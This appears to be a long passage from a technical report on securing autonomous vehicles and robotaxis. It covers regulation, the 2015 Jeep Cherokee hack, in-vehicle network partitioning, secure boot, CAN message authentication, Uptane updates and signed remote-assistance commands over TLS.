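American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves a model before sale. Federal safety standards must be specific and objective, so a flexible safety case does not fit easily within them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compared the two systems in March, when there was no federal regulation specifically for automated driving. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) clearer authority over automated driving. State rules cover some of what federal regulation does not, including California's 2026 rules on remote operations.

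The United States takes part in the UN work through a separate agreement from 1998, under which the forum adopted a parallel global regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public whether the draft was feasible and whether it conflicted with US standards. Adoption doesn't oblige the United States to copy the regulation. Each country is expected to start its own process, and a country that decides it can't incorporate the rules explains why in writing. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the text, but expected the rules to influence how US regulators judge safety evidence.

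The firmest federal rule in this area restricts who can supply the technology. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted connected-vehicle technology from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The rule covers software for automated driving and external communications from model year 2027, and communications hardware from model year 2030. It applies to passenger vehicles, and the department left heavier trucks for a separate rule.

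The rule is based on the concern that a foreign government could order a supplier to hide a back door or misuse an update, and that inspection might not find it. This attack path is real, and a manufacturer could easily underrate it in its TARA. But the rule restricts parts only by origin, so it would bar a well-made Chinese modem but not an American one with a weak password. In the resume example, it addresses the threat from a hostile supplier but not the one from a stolen account.

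China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a Level 4 vehicle must respond to a failure by stopping in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. After such a stop, a Level 3 system may reactivate only once the powertrain has been restarted, so a "resume driving" message alone would not be enough. The summary lists no such condition for Level 4, where remote messages are more likely to be used.

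China has a mandatory standard specifically for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also sets technical requirements and test methods for areas such as external connections and stored data. In a UN meeting report carried by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's delegate said the national rule on automated driving similarly builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

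### Does designing security in beat adding it later?

Early design matters most when a fix needs hardware or a different layout. In the resume example, a software update could add the random number and the second approval to vehicles already on the road, but it could not give the driving computer a protected place to store keys or create a second path to the brakes. If those are missing, the operator has to recall the vehicles, restrict what they do or accept the risk.

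Experience with older cars partly supports setting security requirements before a vehicle is built. After researchers demonstrated a remote attack on a Jeep in 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles for a software fix, and the mobile carrier blocked the route used in the attack. These late repairs worked, but they were expensive and came only after outsiders had found the flaw. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU because the model didn't meet Regulation 155. This suggests that reworking its electronics wasn't worth the money, although the Macan was an old design and its electric successor was about to go on sale.

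The evidence from software in general is weaker than engineers often suggest when they say that a defect costs many times more to fix late than early. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Menzies and colleagues studied 171 software projects and found no consistent sign that issues took longer to resolve the later they were fixed. They did not study vehicles, where a late fix may need a recall and new safety tests, but their result is a reason to doubt any single multiplier used to promote security by design.

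In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) listed threats for each layer of a vehicle's software and planned the defences from that list. In their design, a verified backup takes over if a detector flags the main module as faulty or compromised. They tested two detection methods on a QCar, a small research vehicle, by blinding its depth camera and tampering with its perception software, and reported that both worked. The results support planning a backup in advance, but they can't show that early planning works better than adding defences later, because the study had no retrofitted car for comparison.

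A fair comparison would follow similar vehicles, some designed around a threat analysis and some patched afterwards, and count the serious flaws that equally skilled attackers found in each. The contest results from Wang and colleagues come closest to this, but they don't separate vehicles by how they were designed. A competent TARA should catch the weak passwords and poor authorisation they recorded, but a company can also fix many such flaws cheaply after launch. On current evidence, the claim looks right for architecture but unproven for ordinary software flaws.

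A certificate under Regulation 155 shows that an authority found the manufacturer's processes adequate. A type approval also shows that the authority checked the design documents and tested some of the protections. Neither measures the chance of a successful attack. The regulation also requires authorities to focus their tests on risks rated high in the manufacturer's own assessment. If the robotaxi team had rated the stolen-account risk 2 instead of 5, an examiner might never have tested it.

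The best argument against process-based standards is that a company can have tidy procedures and a badly protected car. Defenders reply that fixed tests age quickly. A test list from 2015 would have barely covered cloud accounts, and manufacturers would have had no legal reason to look beyond it. Defenders can also point out that Regulation 155 involves more than paperwork, since it includes tests on real vehicles, yearly reports and the authority's power to refuse or withdraw approval. Authorities must also share their methods and minimum performance levels with one another, which makes a lenient authority easier to spot.

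This reply is sound only if the tests are adversarial enough and the authority has all the relevant information. In May 2026, France, Germany and three other countries proposed that one authority should issue both the company's certificate and the vehicle's approval (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A commenter on an earlier version objected that this would burden manufacturers that use several authorities. China's combination of management duties and set tests seems the better model, provided examiners may also try attacks that are not on the list.

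The same argument is now beginning about AI. An October 2026 proposal from the Netherlands, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes for data, model development, testing and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to repeat the approval for each model update. Manufacturers could then fix dangerous flaws faster, but a vehicle on the road could be running a version that nobody outside the company had tested.

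Processes also need a company to run them. In May 2026 Germany asked the UN working party what the legal basis is for duties that continue after production ends, and what happens to vehicle safety if the manufacturer closes. If a robotaxi design were abandoned, nobody would be responsible for updating its original threat analysis when a new attack appeared.

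## Protecting the computers, wiring and software updates inside the vehicle

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take over parts of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee through the mobile phone network. At 5 to 10 mph they could shut down the engine, disable the brakes and control the steering, according to the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*. At any speed they could operate the door locks, turn signals and radio. An attacker could have done this from anywhere on the carrier's national network.

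### The missing boundary in the Jeep

In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) explain that they picked the Jeep because it had many wireless connections and a simple internal layout. One of its two CAN buses linked the brakes, steering and engine, and the other linked comfort equipment such as the seats and air conditioning. The entertainment unit, which had its own cellular connection, was connected to both buses, so nothing in the wiring stopped its messages from reaching the steering.

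The unit's main processor could not send CAN messages itself, so the researchers altered the firmware, or built-in software, of a second chip that could. The Jeep had no signature check to detect the altered firmware and no barrier between the networks. Either would have made the attack much harder.

Electronic messages could control the Jeep's steering only because the car had parking and lane-keeping assistance. Valasek and Miller warned that new features of this kind make new attacks possible. An autonomous vehicle is the extreme case because its computer must be able to steer and brake at any speed, and anyone who can impersonate that computer can do the same.

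Fiat Chrysler offered its software fix on 16 July, and on 22 July the carrier, Sprint, closed the network port used in the attack. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the recalled vehicles still needed the fix because someone within about 30 metres could get in through the Wi-Fi hotspot, although only about 3% of owners subscribed to it.

The company never accepted that the flaw was legally a defect. It argued that the attack had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. That was true of the first attack, but the finished code could work remotely on other vehicles, and the researchers were about to publish much of it. There is no sign that anyone used the flaw maliciously. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) covers 30 complaints and field reports of suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after a magazine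 described the demonstration, and confirms none.

The entertainment unit's supplier, Harman, also sold similar units to Audi, Bentley and Volkswagen. Hackett (2016), in *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi*, reported that NHTSA spent five months checking these and found no reason to suspect the same flaw. Audi and Bentley had divided their cars' communications into separate domains. Audi also kept online services and Wi-Fi on their own hardware module, with a gateway between domains, according to CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio*. This is decent evidence that separation helps, although the software differed too. NHTSA also relied on technical information from the companies, so its finding doesn't show how well an Audi would have withstood the months of work that went into hacking the Jeep.

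### Gateways and partitions

The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) advised manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment, diagnostic and remote communications systems, or to limit access to them carefully. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 22 of 32 industry stakeholders also wanted safety-critical systems on separate networks as far as possible, though some had reservations about complete separation.

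A gateway is a small computer that connects two networks and passes only the messages on a fixed list. It can pass the vehicle's speed to the entertainment unit, so that the volume rises on a motorway, and block any message from the entertainment unit to the brakes. A robotaxi passenger who presses "pull over" on the screen needs the request to reach the ADS, so the designer can't cut the connection altogether, though that would be safer. The designer can instead allow that one message in a fixed format and let the ADS choose where to stop. Each message on the list is also a possible route for an attacker, so a gateway with a long, carelessly chosen list gives little protection.

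The newer layout of zone controllers and a central computer saves wiring and makes updates easier (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles*). But it also complicates security, because functions that used to run in separate boxes may share a processor, and a gateway can't filter messages that never leave the chip.

Designers then have to separate the vehicle's systems in software. A hypervisor is a small program that divides a computer into partitions, each with its own operating system. It uses the processor's memory controls to stop the entertainment partition from reading or changing the driving partition's memory. It also reserves processor time for each partition, so a frozen video player can't delay a braking decision. Cameras, network chips and other devices that write to memory directly need similar limits, or an attacker could use one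 to bypass the hypervisor's memory protection.

The hypervisor is the weak point, because a flaw in it can open every partition at once. Sghaier and colleagues criticise an earlier survey for leaving out attacks that start in a low-privilege part, such as infotainment, and work their way up to functions such as collision avoidance. A cautious design therefore keeps the controller that can stop the vehicle on a separate chip with its own software. This costs more, but it prevents the same cause from disabling both the driving computer and its backup.

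### Secure boot

An attacker who can replace the hypervisor does not need to break out of a partition. Secure boot defends against such a replacement. It starts with a root of trust, a protected chip or chip area that holds keys and runs the first check. The chip maker writes a short program permanently into the chip, and the vehicle maker then burns a public key, or a fingerprint of one, into fuses that nobody can reset.

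When the computer powers up, the permanent program checks the signature on the next piece of software, the bootloader, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader checks the hypervisor in the same way, the hypervisor checks the operating systems, and the operating systems check the applications. This last check should cover the AI models as well as the ordinary code. If any piece has been altered, it fails its check and does not run. If the second chip in the Jeep's entertainment unit had checked its firmware this way, it would not have run the altered version.

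Higgins and colleagues worry that a vehicle in a tunnel can't compare its software with the manufacturer's copy, and they suggest making the code read-only while the vehicle is out of contact. Secure boot solves much of this problem because the vehicle carries everything it needs for the check. But the check happens at start-up, and a robotaxi may run all day between restarts. An attacker who exploits a flaw in genuine software can change what is in memory without touching the stored copy. The read-only rule would still help protect the stored copy, where a change would last longer.

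A two-year-old version of the software still has a valid signature, even if ways to attack it are now widely known. To block such versions, the chip can store a minimum version number that can only increase, and reject any software below it.

Designers also need a plan for when a computer's software fails its startup check. The computer can start from a second, known-good copy, but a vehicle with no good copy should stay parked. A brake controller that resets on the road has to work again within a fraction of a second, which may leave time to check only its most critical code before it starts.

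### Messages that prove where they came from

Secure boot protects the software on each computer but not the messages the computers send each other. Every CAN message starts with an identifier that indicates its contents, such as brake pressure. If two devices transmit at once, the message with the lower identifier goes through. Each message also carries a checksum, but it uses no key, so any device can calculate a correct one for a forged message. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha (2026) point out in *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* that receivers can't detect replayed messages either.

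A gateway cannot protect a component from a malicious device on the same bus. Sghaier and colleagues mention a Toyota RAV4 that thieves stole in 2022 by attacking its CAN bus through a JBL speaker. Defending against this kind of attack requires checking each message.

The usual check comes from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes common software standards. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), or SecOC, normally uses a MAC. Suppose the driving computer wants to send a brake request:

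1. The driving computer and the brake controller already share a secret key of, ideally, at least 128 bits. Both also keep a counter, which AUTOSAR calls a freshness value.
2. The driving computer calculates a MAC over an identifier for the message, the brake request and the full counter.
3. It keeps only part of the result, because a classic CAN message holds just 8 bytes of data. In the most common layout for short messages it sends the brake request, the last 8 bits of the counter and the first 24 bits of the MAC.
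4. The brake controller works out the full counter from those 8 bits, repeats the calculation and compares the tags. If they match, it acts on the request. Otherwise it discards the message.

The security data takes up 4 of the 8 bytes, which is why the tag is so short. In formula form:

tag = first 24 bits of MAC(key, identifier + data + full counter)

The counter stops replays even though only its last 8 bits are sent with each message. Suppose the brake controller last accepted message 1,010, and an attacker resends message 1,000, whose last 8 bits equal 232. The next number above 1,010 with the same last 8 bits is 1,256, so the controller calculates the tag for 1,256, finds that it doesn't match the one in the message, and drops the message.

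Some of AUTOSAR's options weaken this protection. One profile uses no counter, so a recorded message would pass verification if replayed. AUTOSAR restricts this profile to systems without a synchronised counter. An override can also let messages through after they fail verification. This may be useful during development, but a vehicle shipped with the override switched on would lose the protection of the authentication tags.

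If every control unit on a bus has the same key, an intruder in the weakest one can forge messages from all the others. Giving each group of messages its own key limits which messages the intruder can forge. A hardware security module is a protected area that calculates authentication tags without revealing the key. It stops an intruder from copying the key and using it elsewhere, but an intruder who controls the unit can still use the module to produce valid tags.

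### How long a forger would need

A 24-bit tag has 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible values. An attacker who guesses blindly 100 times a second would need about 47 hours on average to find a valid tag, and would have an even chance of success after about 32 hours. A device hidden in a robotaxi that runs 16 hours a day could make that many guesses in two or three days.

A single forged message is less serious for braking than for commands that need to work only once, such as unlocking the doors or putting a control unit into a service mode. Control messages typically repeat many times a second, so one forged brake request among genuine ones may last only a hundredth of a second before the next genuine one replaces it.

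The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a rule for choosing the length in NIST's *Block Cipher Modes*:

tag length in bits ≥ log2(failed attempts allowed ÷ acceptable risk)

If a designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance that any forgery gets through, a 24-bit tag allows 16 failed attempts before the vehicle must retire the key. An attacker making 100 guesses a second reaches that limit in less than a fifth of a second. NIST's example allows 1,024 failures at the same risk, which requires a tag of at least 30 bits.

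AUTOSAR's "verify attempts" setting controls how many times the receiver retries one message with different counter values, in case the sender's and receiver's counters have drifted apart. It does not impose such a limit, and the retries make forgery easier. If the receiver tries five counter values, each forged tag has five chances to match, and the average time to a successful forgery falls from 47 hours to about 9.

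An attacker can exploit an enforced limit on bad messages. If the brake controller stops accepting a key after 16 of them, the attacker can send 16 on purpose and leave the vehicle without its normal brake commands. The controller could slow down its checks instead, but it might then miss genuine requests. A better response is for a driverless vehicle to raise an alarm after a few failures and bring itself to a stop through a separate channel that the attacker can't reach, which is another reason to include one in the design.

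Longer tags avoid most of this trade-off. At the same rate of guessing, a 28-bit tag, which AUTOSAR's other main CAN profile uses, lasts about a month on average, a 32-bit tag about 16 months, and a 64-bit tag nearly 6 billion years. In January, NIST (2025) proposed setting a minimum of 32 bits and recommending at least 64 in general. In April, NIST (2025) decided to go ahead with the revision. AUTOSAR's 24-bit and 28-bit profiles would both fall below that minimum, although NIST doesn't regulate cars.

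### More room on newer networks

CAN FD, a newer version of CAN, carries up to 64 bytes of data per message. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha used the space for a full 128-bit tag, 2 bytes of the counter and 46 bytes of encrypted data. In their bench test, a separate adapter recorded torque commands meant for motorway driving and replayed them while the simulated vehicle was braking. An unprotected receiver acted on every replayed command, while the protected one rejected them all and still accepted every genuine command. In simulation, the protection added about 1.3 microseconds per message, less than 1% of the time the message spends on the wire.

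Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's design also specifies how the counter survives a restart, which AUTOSAR leaves to each manufacturer. Otherwise, an attacker who can cut the power could reset the counter and replay old messages. The design saves a ceiling for the counter to permanent memory before using the values below it, and resumes from that ceiling after a restart. However, a restarted receiver may reject up to 1,536 genuine messages. At 100 messages a second, that is about 15 seconds, far too long for a brake controller on the road.

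Writing the ceiling more often cuts the loss to 24 messages, or about a quarter of a second, but wears out the memory faster. The published estimate of the memory's life is 8.3 years with the original setting, and the same arithmetic gives about seven weeks with the shorter interval. A real vehicle would need more durable memory or a safe way to resynchronise after a restart. The test also had both ends of the bus on a single chip, so it supports the method but does not show how it would behave in a vehicle.

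Cameras and lidar produce far more data than either kind of CAN can carry, so they usually connect over Ethernet. The designer can protect these connections with MACsec, a standard that encrypts and authenticates each Ethernet frame between two neighbouring devices. MACsec normally adds a 128-bit tag, which a forger has no realistic chance of guessing, and a frame number that lets the receiver detect replayed frames. Network chips can do this work at full speed.

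MACsec protects data one link at a time. Each switch normally decrypts the frame and encrypts it again for the next link, so an attacker who controls a switch can change the contents. SecOC's tag can travel from the sending computer to the receiving one through every switch and gateway, as long as none of them needs to rewrite the message. But SecOC doesn't hide the data, and short tags are poorly suited to a camera stream. A sensible design would use MACsec on the vehicle's Ethernet links and keep SecOC, with longer tags wherever they fit, for commands to the brakes or steering. CAN XL, the successor to CAN FD, has a draft scheme similar to MACsec, but Krishnamoorthy and Nandha note that older CAN networks have no built-in equivalent.

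### Updates that survive a stolen key

Owners in the Jeep recall received a software update on a USB drive by post. The FBI pointed out that a criminal could also post a drive containing malicious software. If the vehicle checks the update's signature, it matters much less whether the update arrives by post or over the air. But a single signing key on an update server is a tempting target, because whoever steals it can take over every vehicle that accepts updates signed with it.

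Uptane is an open standard for securing vehicle software updates that grew out of work at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute. Its designers assumed that an attacker would eventually break into a server or steal a key, so they divided signing authority among several keys to prevent anyone from forging an update with just one. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect their updates, and Uptane is one way to do so.

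An Uptane system has two separate repositories of signed information. The image repository lists all approved software, and people sign that list with keys kept offline, for example in a safe. The director repository specifies which software each vehicle should install. It has to respond to vehicles around the clock, so its keys are on a connected server. A vehicle's main computer installs an update only if both repositories list the same file with the same cryptographic fingerprint.

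Each source also divides its signatures among four roles:

- Root keys say which keys are valid for the other roles and can replace them. They stay offline, and a set number of people have to sign together.
- Targets keys sign the names, sizes and fingerprints of the software files.
- Snapshot keys sign a list of which target lists are current, which stops an attacker from mixing files from different releases.
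- Timestamp keys sign a short-lived notice of the latest snapshot. If an attacker keeps feeding the vehicle old notices to hide an urgent repair, they expire and the vehicle can raise an alarm.

A vehicle also rejects software with a lower release number than the software already installed. If a new version is faulty, the operator can't just send the old one again. The manufacturer has to reissue the old code under a higher number.

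| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The download server, but no keys | Block or delay updates | Vehicles reject altered and expired files |
| The director and its online keys | Withhold updates, or choose a bad combination of genuine files | Computers that make the full check reject new malicious files and older releases |
| The offline key that signs software | Approve a malicious file | Vehicles install it only if the director also names it |
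| Both the director's keys and the offline signing key | Install malicious software | Holders of the root keys can revoke the stolen keys, but an infected vehicle may need repair by hand |

Some small control units lack the memory for the full check, so they verify only the director's signature and rely on the vehicle's main computer for the rest. An attacker who controls both the director and the main computer could then send these units any software. Brake and steering controllers should do the full check themselves, even if that requires a more expensive chip.

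Uptane can't deliver an update if the connection is blocked. It also needs a reliable source of time, because a vehicle with the wrong clock may accept an expired notice or reject a valid one.

### What a signature cannot prove

A signature proves which company released a piece of software, but not that the code is safe. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added a back door to the company's network software while it was being built, and the company then signed the software and sent it to customers. Secure boot and Uptane would both have accepted such an update.

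Autonomous vehicles contain a lot of code that the manufacturer didn't write. Haque and colleagues cite a catalogue that lists 107 ways to attack a software supply chain and links them to 94 real incidents. They also cite a study that found 4,669 malicious files in PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and traced three-quarters of the flagged packages to end users' projects. Open-source driving systems such as Autoware and Baidu's Apollo use Python largely for tools and machine learning, so a malicious package may reach a developer's computer or a build server before it reaches a vehicle. From there, it can get into software that the company signs without knowing about the malicious code.

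The speed-critical parts of these systems are mostly in C++, where faulty code can write outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers have exploited such errors for decades. Higgins and colleagues discuss coding rules, which reduce these errors but don't eliminate them, and the language Rust, which prevents most of them unless programmers use its unsafe mode. They also describe CHERI, a change to the processor that limits which memory each part of a program can access. CHERI looks attractive for vehicles because developers can keep much of their existing C++ code, but it requires new chips.

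A software bill of materials lists every component in a release, including the libraries that other libraries depend on. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, the operator can look up which vehicles contain that library instead of asking each supplier. The list has to match the software in the vehicle, so the build system should produce it automatically with each release.

### Patching faster than attackers can work

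Operators will have far more flaws to look up than they did a year ago. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in the year to mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, so most will never affect a vehicle, but an operator can't know in advance which ones will. Repairs are also falling behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) described a VulnCheck review of one public ledger of flaws found by AI, in which 217 were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers.

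The Jeep recall shows how slow repairs can be when they depend on owners. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 38% of the vehicles as repaired in its first return, from October 2015, 68% in January 2016 and 98% in January 2017. By July 2017 about 19,000 vehicles were still unrepaired, including some that owners had scrapped or exported.

A robotaxi operator can update its vehicles much faster, because it controls them and can install the software overnight at a depot. Testing then becomes the main delay, but rushing it is risky because a security fix that makes the vehicle brake late could do more harm than the original flaw. Good partitioning shortens the testing. If the modem software runs in its own partition and exchanges only a few well-defined messages with the ADS, engineers can fix it and retest those messages without repeating the whole safety case for the driving.

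Some flaws need a stopgap before a software update can be installed. Sprint protected the Jeeps from long-range attack by closing one port in its own network, which required no change to the cars. An operator can prepare similar measures, such as a gateway rule that blocks one type of message or a restriction that keeps affected vehicles off motorways. These should be designed and tested in advance, because a hurried gateway rule could also block a message the vehicle needs in order to stop.

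Vehicles commonly stay on the road for more than a decade, longer than many chip and software suppliers provide support. A manufacturer can plan for this with spare memory for larger updates, replaceable cryptographic keys and contracts that require suppliers to keep fixing their parts. But no update can change a chip's permanent start-up program, so if someone finds a serious flaw in it, the operator will have to replace the computer, restrict the vehicle's use or take it off the road.

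## Encrypting and authenticating the link between vehicle and operator

A remote command, such as the "resume driving" message in the earlier example, starts on an assistant's screen, perhaps a thousand miles from the vehicle. It crosses the operator's servers and a mobile network to reach the onboard computers. An attacker on that route could try to forge, change, replay or hold back the message, and encryption alone doesn't prevent all four.

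### Signing the command

The assistant first logs in with a password and a hardware key, a small device that signs a random challenge from the login server. An attacker who has stolen only the password therefore can't log in. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature that a fake login page collects won't work on the real one.

The backend then checks whether this person may send this command to this vehicle. Waymo said in its letter to Senator Markey that each account can use only the features its holder is certified for. Tesla said its assistants connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns them that vehicle. A check like this stops an employee, or a thief with the employee's login, from connecting to any car they choose in the fleet.

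If the backend agrees, the assistant's hardware key signs a short message. A format that meets the requirements in the earlier example might look like this:

| Field | Example | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Car 1207 | Sending the command to a different car |
| Command | Resume from the current stop | Turning "stay" into "resume" |
| Random number from the vehicle | Issued within the last 30 seconds | Replaying the message at a later stop |
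| Expiry time | Five seconds after signing | Holding the message back until the scene has changed |
| Assistant's certificate | Valid until the end of the shift | Commands from strangers or former staff |
| Signature over all the other fields | 64 bytes | Forging or altering any of them |

The random number and the expiry time deliberately overlap. The number works even if the vehicle's clock is wrong, and the expiry time can be much shorter than 30 seconds.

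### The TLS handshake

The signed command travels over Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects ordinary web traffic. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) is the current text of the standard and replaced the 2018 text in July. TLS always authenticates the server, but authenticating the client is optional, so a designer who wants mutual authentication must enable it. The vehicle is usually the client, because mobile networks tend to block incoming connections.

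1. The vehicle sends a fresh random number, a list of the algorithms it supports and a key share. The key share is the public half of a key pair that the vehicle makes for this connection and then discards.
2. The backend replies with its own random number and key share. Each side combines its own private half with the other's public half, and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper who has seen only the public halves can't work it out. Both sides encrypt everything from here on.
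3. The backend asks for the vehicle's certificate, sends its own and signs the whole exchange so far. The vehicle checks the certificate against an authority it trusts. This stops a fake base station or a hijacked router from posing as the backend.
4. The vehicle sends its certificate and a signature of its own. Without this step, a laptop could pose as a robotaxi and show the assistants false video.
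5. Each side also sends a MAC over the exchange. If an attacker deleted the stronger algorithms from the vehicle's list in the first step, the two sides' records won't match and the connection fails.

The backend may start sending data before the vehicle's certificate arrives, but Rescorla points out that this data goes to an unauthenticated party. An operator should therefore send no commands until the vehicle has proved its identity.

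Both sides then derive the keys for the session. TLS does this in several stages, but the principle is:

session key = derive(shared secret, label for the direction, fingerprint of the handshake)

The separate labels give each direction its own key, so a vehicle won't accept its own messages if an attacker sends them back. The fingerprint covers the fresh random numbers, so every connection has different keys and messages recorded from an earlier connection won't work in a new one. Because both sides discard their private halves, someone who later steals the backend's certificate key can't use it to decrypt earlier recordings, a property called forward secrecy.

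TLS then splits the data into records and protects each one with authenticated encryption, which hides the contents and adds a tag that reveals any change. Both sides count the records from zero and mix the count into the calculation:

per-record input = secret starting value XOR sequence number

(XOR combines two numbers bit by bit.) If an attacker repeats, drops or reorders a record, the receiver's count no longer matches the sender's, so the check fails and the connection closes.

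The sequence number doesn't measure time, though. An attacker who controls a router could hold back a record and everything behind it for a minute, then release them in order, and every tag would still verify. The assistant may have approved the move while the road was clear, and the firefighters may have come back since then. The vehicle can detect the delay only through the expiry time or its own random number.

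When the message arrives, the vehicle's modem removes the TLS layer and passes the signed command to the computer that keeps the vehicle stopped. That computer checks the signature, the certificate and the other fields itself, then marks the random number as used. An intruder in the modem can therefore block the command but can't forge a new one. The ADS separately checks that the path is clear before the vehicle moves.

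### Which two ends?

TLS protects data between the two machines that ran the handshake. In a common layout, the assistant's computer has one TLS connection to the backend and the vehicle has another. The backend decrypts data from one connection and re-encrypts it for the other, so it can read every picture and alter any command that isn't separately signed. A company with this layout can truthfully say that it encrypts all its communications, but the encryption is end-to-end only if the intended endpoint is the company rather than the assistant.

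The difference matters because many people and systems can access a backend. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that moving control functions to the cloud extends trust to cloud providers, software suppliers and anyone with access to the programming interfaces. It lists compromised credentials among the failures that can change how a machine physically behaves.

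Signing each command where it originates prevents the backend from inventing or altering commands. Tesla already does this for apps that send commands to customers' cars, such as unlocking the doors. According to Tesla's *Developer's Guide to Virtual Keys*, the car obeys a command only if the matching public key is stored in the car. A trusted user must approve each new key, which the company says keeps out even its own backend. Cars bought through Tesla's business programme are an exception, because Tesla can add an app's key to them automatically. A robotaxi fleet is similar to these cars because it has no private owner to approve keys. The operator would need a separate authority, with its own staff and servers, to certify remote assistants. Otherwise, an intruder in the backend could certify a new one.

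According to the documentation for Tesla's command software on pkg.go.dev (2024), each command carries an expiry time, set to one minute in the example code, and the two ends share session data that blocks replays. The software calls the sending end a "signer", although the documentation acknowledges that the term is inaccurate because the sender uses a shared key. The shared key is enough for the car to authenticate a command, but it wouldn't prove to a crash investigator who sent it, whereas a digital signature could.

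The same software can also sign a message that every vehicle trusting the key will accept. Robotaxi designers should not allow such messages for any command that sets a vehicle moving, so that a single message can't set the whole fleet moving.

### What origin signing costs

An operator that signs commands at their origin has to issue, protect and replace a key for every assistant. If only the vehicle can decrypt the commands, the backend also can't be used to detect that one account is releasing 200 cars a minute. The simplest answer is to sign the command but let the backend read it. Tesla's software has a mode like this for a proxy that must check an app's permissions, and it encrypts sensitive data such as live camera streams separately.

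A more flexible approach is to nest one layer of protection inside another. *OSCORE-capable Proxies* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, describes this for a compact protocol that small devices use. The inner layer protects the message between its two endpoints, and the outer layer protects it between one endpoint and an intermediate server. A vehicle operator could leave the vehicle's identity and the type of command in the outer layer for the backend to check, and keep the rest private.

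Recovery is also harder, because if a fire destroys the hardware that certifies assistants, the backend can't replace it. The design exists to prevent that. Waymo told Markey that it reassigns work automatically if one of its four assistance centres goes down. With origin signing, the backup centre also needs working keys. The operator needs spare keys in a safe as well, because if all the normal ones fail and there are no spares, staff have to drive out to every stopped car.

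Even when commands are signed, the backend still controls what the assistant sees. If an intruder in the backend substitutes video of an empty road, an honest assistant will sign a genuine "resume" message. The vehicle therefore needs to authenticate its video, including a timestamp in each frame, so that the assistant's computer can reject fake or old footage.

### Delay and bandwidth

Encryption adds little delay compared with sending the data over the network. In Minneapolis, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, measured an average round trip of 36.6 milliseconds between their research vehicle and a nearby cloud server. A new TLS connection over TCP, the internet's usual transport protocol, takes two round trips before the vehicle can send its first protected message, or about 73 milliseconds at that average. This delay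 occurs when the vehicle connects, not each time an assistant clicks a button.

Handshakes take longer over longer routes. Motional's one-way delays are 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant and 80 milliseconds back, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. With those delays, a handshake that needs two round trips would take about three-quarters of a second. A handshake with a server closer to the vehicle than the assistant is should be quicker.

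Once the connection is open, encryption and authentication mainly add a few bytes to each packet. Fezeu and colleagues give the data rate of one camera as 8 megabits per second. A 16-byte authentication tag on each 1,200-byte packet adds about 0.1 megabits per second, or 1.3%. A processor core with built-in encryption instructions can typically encrypt over a gigabyte per second, so encrypting this video would use roughly a thousandth of the core's capacity.

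The Minneapolis tests indirectly support these estimates. WebRTC, a video-calling system that always encrypts, delivered frames with less delay than RTSP, an older streaming protocol that often runs unencrypted. WebRTC also adapts its picture quality to the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of encryption, but encryption clearly wasn't the bottleneck. Network capacity was a bigger obstacle. Four cameras and a lidar would need about 309 megabits per second, while the best carrier's average upload rate was under 78.

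*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a one-way delay of about 23 milliseconds for driving commands, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 0.2 metres. If encryption added a tenth of a millisecond, the car would travel less than a millimetre further. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a link between two Hungarian cities with a round trip of about 30 milliseconds, or 120 including software and actuators. The link's designers did not use a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel around all traffic, because of its overhead. That is reasonable if the messages themselves are protected, but otherwise the commands would depend entirely on the security of the mobile network.

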